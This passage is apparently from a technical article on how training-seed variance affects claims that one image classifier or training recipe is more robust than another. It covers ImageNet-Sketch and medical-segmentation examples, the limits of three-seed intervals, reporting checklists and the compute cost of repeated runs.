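If both recipes vary equally, this adds twice the seed variance. $\delta$ should be the distribution-wise standard deviation, because $\mathrm{SE}_{\text{files}}$ already accounts for chance variation on individual images.

For ImageNet-Sketch, Jordan estimated $\delta$ at 0.257 points. With that value for both recipes, the standard error in the example doubles to 0.41 points and $z$ falls to 1.45. The accuracy difference between the two checkpoint files may therefore not reflect a difference between the recipes. The table repeats the calculation for other test sizes, assuming that exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the images.

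| Test images | $z$ for the files | $z$ for the recipes | Gap needed for files | Gap needed for recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 1.24 points | 1.43 points |
| 50,900 | 3.03 | 1.45 | 0.39 points | 0.81 points |
| Unlimited | – | 1.65 | – | 0.71 points |

With 5,000 images, the number in RobustBench's ImageNet tests, a 0.6-point gap isn't good evidence that two checkpoint files differ, let alone their training recipes. Most of the error comes from the choice of images, so a larger test set would help. With 50,900 images, most of the error comes from the seeds, so adding more images would not make a 0.6-point gap between two single runs significant evidence that the recipes differ.

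These figures depend on the spread Jordan measured across ResNet-18s, which he trained from scratch for 100 passes with only random crops and flips. A large pretrained Transformer might vary less or more. In this example, the gap between recipes would be significant if $\delta$ were below about 0.165 points. A study that has to take its seed spread from other work could report this break-even value so readers can judge whether the true spread is likely to be smaller.

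Researchers who compare their own model with a library checkpoint face a further limit, because they can retrain only their own. Even if they trained it enough times to know its average exactly, the single run behind the library checkpoint would still contribute its full seed variance, and $z$ would rise only to 1.85.

The formula also assumes that the two models' training runs are independent. If both models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained checkpoint, some of the random variation from pretraining may cancel out, and the conclusion applies only to fine-tuning from that checkpoint. A clear difference between recipes also doesn't show that the architecture caused it, because architecture and training usually change together.

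### A seed term for medical imaging

Medical imaging studies often have small test sets, and their seed effects can be larger. Christodoulou and colleagues developed a way to estimate the probability that a model reported as better is no better than the model it was compared with. The probability was above 5% in 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation (outlining an organ or tumour in a scan) papers. Their method did not account for differences between training runs.

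Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added the missing term. For segmentation, the original method is a paired t-test with the standard error

$$
\mathrm{SE}_{AB}=\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2+s_B^2-2s_As_B\,r_{AB}}{n}},
$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of each model's scores across cases, and $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between the two models' scores. Sanchez and colleagues add $\delta_A^2+\delta_B^2$ to its square, as in the ImageNet-Sketch example. They set each $\delta$ to one point, based on earlier studies that had retrained the same medical models and found standard deviations between 0.2 and 2.4 points.

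The next table shows the gap needed to reduce the probability of a false claim to 5%. It uses their formula, with their values of 0.197 for the spread across cases and 0.67 for the correlation. Gaps are in hundredths of the Dice score, which measures overlap with a reference outline on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test cases | Gap needed without seed variance | Gap needed with seed variance |
|---|---|---|
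| 100 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.3 |

With 1,000 cases, the required gap triples. Sanchez and colleagues conclude from their simulations that researchers need a gap of more than three points to be confident, for both segmentation and classification. In classification, even a six-point lead in accuracy carried more than a 5% risk of a false claim if the test set had fewer than 300 images.

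Their warning that one-point gaps are "highly likely to yield false claims" whatever the size of the test set is too strong. Under their segmentation formula, a one-point gap on an unlimited test set has a 24% chance of being in the wrong direction. That is far above their 5% limit, but a claim based on such a gap would still be right about three times in four.

The one-point seed spread may also be too high. The retraining studies measured it on test sets of 16 to 188 cases, so part of it is probably chance variation between individual cases, which the formula counts twice. Sanchez and colleagues, who present their work as preliminary, expect the overall spread to shrink on larger datasets but think it could remain substantial for patient subgroups.

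### What three seeds can show

Researchers who retrain their models often use three seeds, which gives only a rough idea of the spread. Li and colleagues used three seeds for each of three versions of their classifier on ImageNet-R. They fine-tuned on part of the dataset and tested on 3,000 other images from it, so the scores measure ordinary accuracy on renditions, not robustness to an unfamiliar shift, but the statistical problem is the same. The table gives accuracy in percent.

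| Version | Original single run | Mean of three new runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom and extra detail | 85.90 | 85.17 | 0.38 |
| The same, with blurred edges | 85.13 | 85.27 | 0.12 |
| The same, with early stopping | 85.63 | 85.13 | 0.37 |

The version that came last in the single runs has the highest mean over three seeds. The original runs used three GPUs and the new ones used one, so the change may not be due to the seed alone.

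The means are within 0.14 points of each other, but the intervals are much wider. For the early-stopping version minus the version with zoom and extra detail, the mean difference is −0.03 points, with a 95% interval from −1.79 to 1.72. Even the narrowest of the three intervals extends 0.72 points either side of its mean. Li and colleagues therefore don't claim that the versions perform equally well.

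The intervals are wide mainly because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. A 95% interval normally extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean, but with three paired differences it has to extend 4.30. If the spread stayed the same, five seeds would narrow the widest interval from about ±1.75 points to ±0.88, and ten seeds to ±0.50.

Pairing the runs by seed number also widened this interval. Pairing helps when a seed that gives a good result for one version tends to do the same for the other, but here good results for one tended to go with bad results for the other. An unpaired calculation from the same standard deviations gives about ±0.85. Researchers should choose between the two methods before they see the results, or they may pick the one that supports their claim.

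### What to report

The information a study needs to publish depends on its claim. Each row of this table adds to the one above it.

| Claim | What to report | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| This file is more robust than that one | Exact weight identifier and hash; library versions; preprocessing and numerical precision; attack settings, if any; per-image predictions | Paired test on the same images |
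| This recipe produces more robust models | Full recipe, including pretraining; every seed; number of runs, including failures; rule for selecting checkpoints | Several runs of each recipe, with seed variance in the error |
| This architecture is more robust | Training data, recipe and tuning effort for every architecture | Matched training, or equally thorough tuning, on every side |

A model's predictions for all of ImageNet-Sketch fit in about 100 kilobytes, at two bytes per class number. With that file and the image names, anyone can run a paired test against a newer model without getting the old one working again.

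A study should report its rule for selecting checkpoints separately, because the rule can matter more than the difference under study. Li and colleagues kept the checkpoint from the epoch that scored best on the same images they used for the reported result. In the original ImageNet-R runs, the final epochs scored 0.7 to 1.1 points lower. Using the final epoch would also have put the early-stopping version slightly ahead of the version with zoom and extra detail, 84.90% to 84.87%. The study reports both sets of scores, so readers can see the effect.

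A study must also disclose how it selected among seeds. Le and Cao argue that choosing the seed with the highest certified robustness amounts to tuning on the test results.

### What conferences ask for

Large machine-learning conferences already require authors to answer questions about reproducibility. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook requires a checklist, which doesn't count towards the page limit. Under its ethics code, submissions should come with enough information to reproduce the results. For released models and other research materials, it lists code, software versions, weights and hyperparameters as examples of what outsiders need. AISTATS (2026) also requires a reproducibility checklist, placed after the references.

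Those examples include much of what a study must report to support a claim about a checkpoint file, but not the file's hash or per-image predictions. They are harder to apply to a downloaded model, because evaluators can't disclose hyperparameters that the developers never published.

According to *Paper information checklist*, a copy of the NeurIPS instructions, authors may answer "no" to the question about error bars if they give a proper justification, such as the computing cost. That is reasonable, since a strict rule would shut out researchers with small budgets. But an author who can't afford a second training run should also limit the conclusion to the checkpoints tested.

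*Standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025) criticizes the checklist for requiring authors to explain how they calculated their error bars but not to release code. This criticism is persuasive for claims about files, because others can calculate the error themselves if the code and weights are public, and an error bar is hard to check without them. Code is not enough for claims about recipes, because someone still has to pay for the extra training runs.

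A checklist question about what each error bar covers could easily fix one ambiguity. In the ImageNet-Sketch example, "±0.4 points" could be a 95% interval for the gap between the files, which would support the claim that the files differ. It could also be one standard error for the gap between the recipes, which would leave the claim about recipes unproven.

### The cost of repeated training

Many researchers don't have the compute to repeat their training. Li and colleagues needed about 210 GPU-hours for one 50-epoch ImageNet run of the version with zoom and extra detail, so training two such versions with three seeds each would take about 1,260 GPU-hours. Their original ImageNet results come from single runs.

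Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) looked for a procedure that needed less computation. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, they studied five tasks in image recognition, language and biology, and varied each source of randomness separately. The choice of examples for the training and test data contributed the most variance. Initial weights usually contributed less than half as much, and hyperparameter search contributed about as much as initial weights.

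Ideally, researchers would repeat everything, including the hyperparameter search, for every run. For 100 runs, this took 1,070 hours. Searching once and then reusing the settings took 21 hours, about 51 times less. The drawback is that all the runs share any luck in the search. If $V$ is the variance of one run and $\rho$ is the average correlation between runs, the variance of the average over $k$ runs is

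$$
\frac{V}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V.
$$

If $\rho$ were 0.5, even 100 runs would be only about as informative as two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend changing as much as possible between runs, including the data split, data order and augmentation, because this lowers the correlation without requiring more computation. Changing only the initial weights, which they describe as the predominant approach, never gave more information than about two ideal runs on any of their tasks. Changing everything except the hyperparameters gave as much information as between two and 100 ideal runs, depending on the task.

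They also propose a different rule, which declares recipe A better than recipe B if A wins at least 75% of paired runs and the confidence interval for that percentage excludes 50%. In their simulations, comparing single runs gave false positives about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements. With 50 runs, their rule reduced these rates to about 5% and 30%. The 75% threshold is a convention, but it separates the size of an effect from the certainty about it. If two recipes varied like Jordan's ResNet-18s on ImageNet-Sketch, an average gap of about 0.25 points in true accuracy would meet the threshold. Two single runs would need to differ by about 0.8 points before anyone could be confident that a gap existed.

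For pretrained models, the most practical way to reduce compute is to repeat only the fine-tuning. This fully tests a claim such as "starting from this checkpoint, recipe A gives more robust models than recipe B", but not a claim about the whole recipe, including pretraining. Researchers could reduce compute further by repeating only the two or three closest competitors, because a ten-point gap on a natural shift is unlikely to be due to the seed.

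Jordan's simple formula for predicting how much test scores vary between runs does not work for robustness evaluations. It uses only the error rate and the number of test images, and it was very accurate for two-class versions of CIFAR-10. But it assumes that the runs hardly differ in true accuracy, and his ImageNet experiments showed that this assumption fails under distribution shift.
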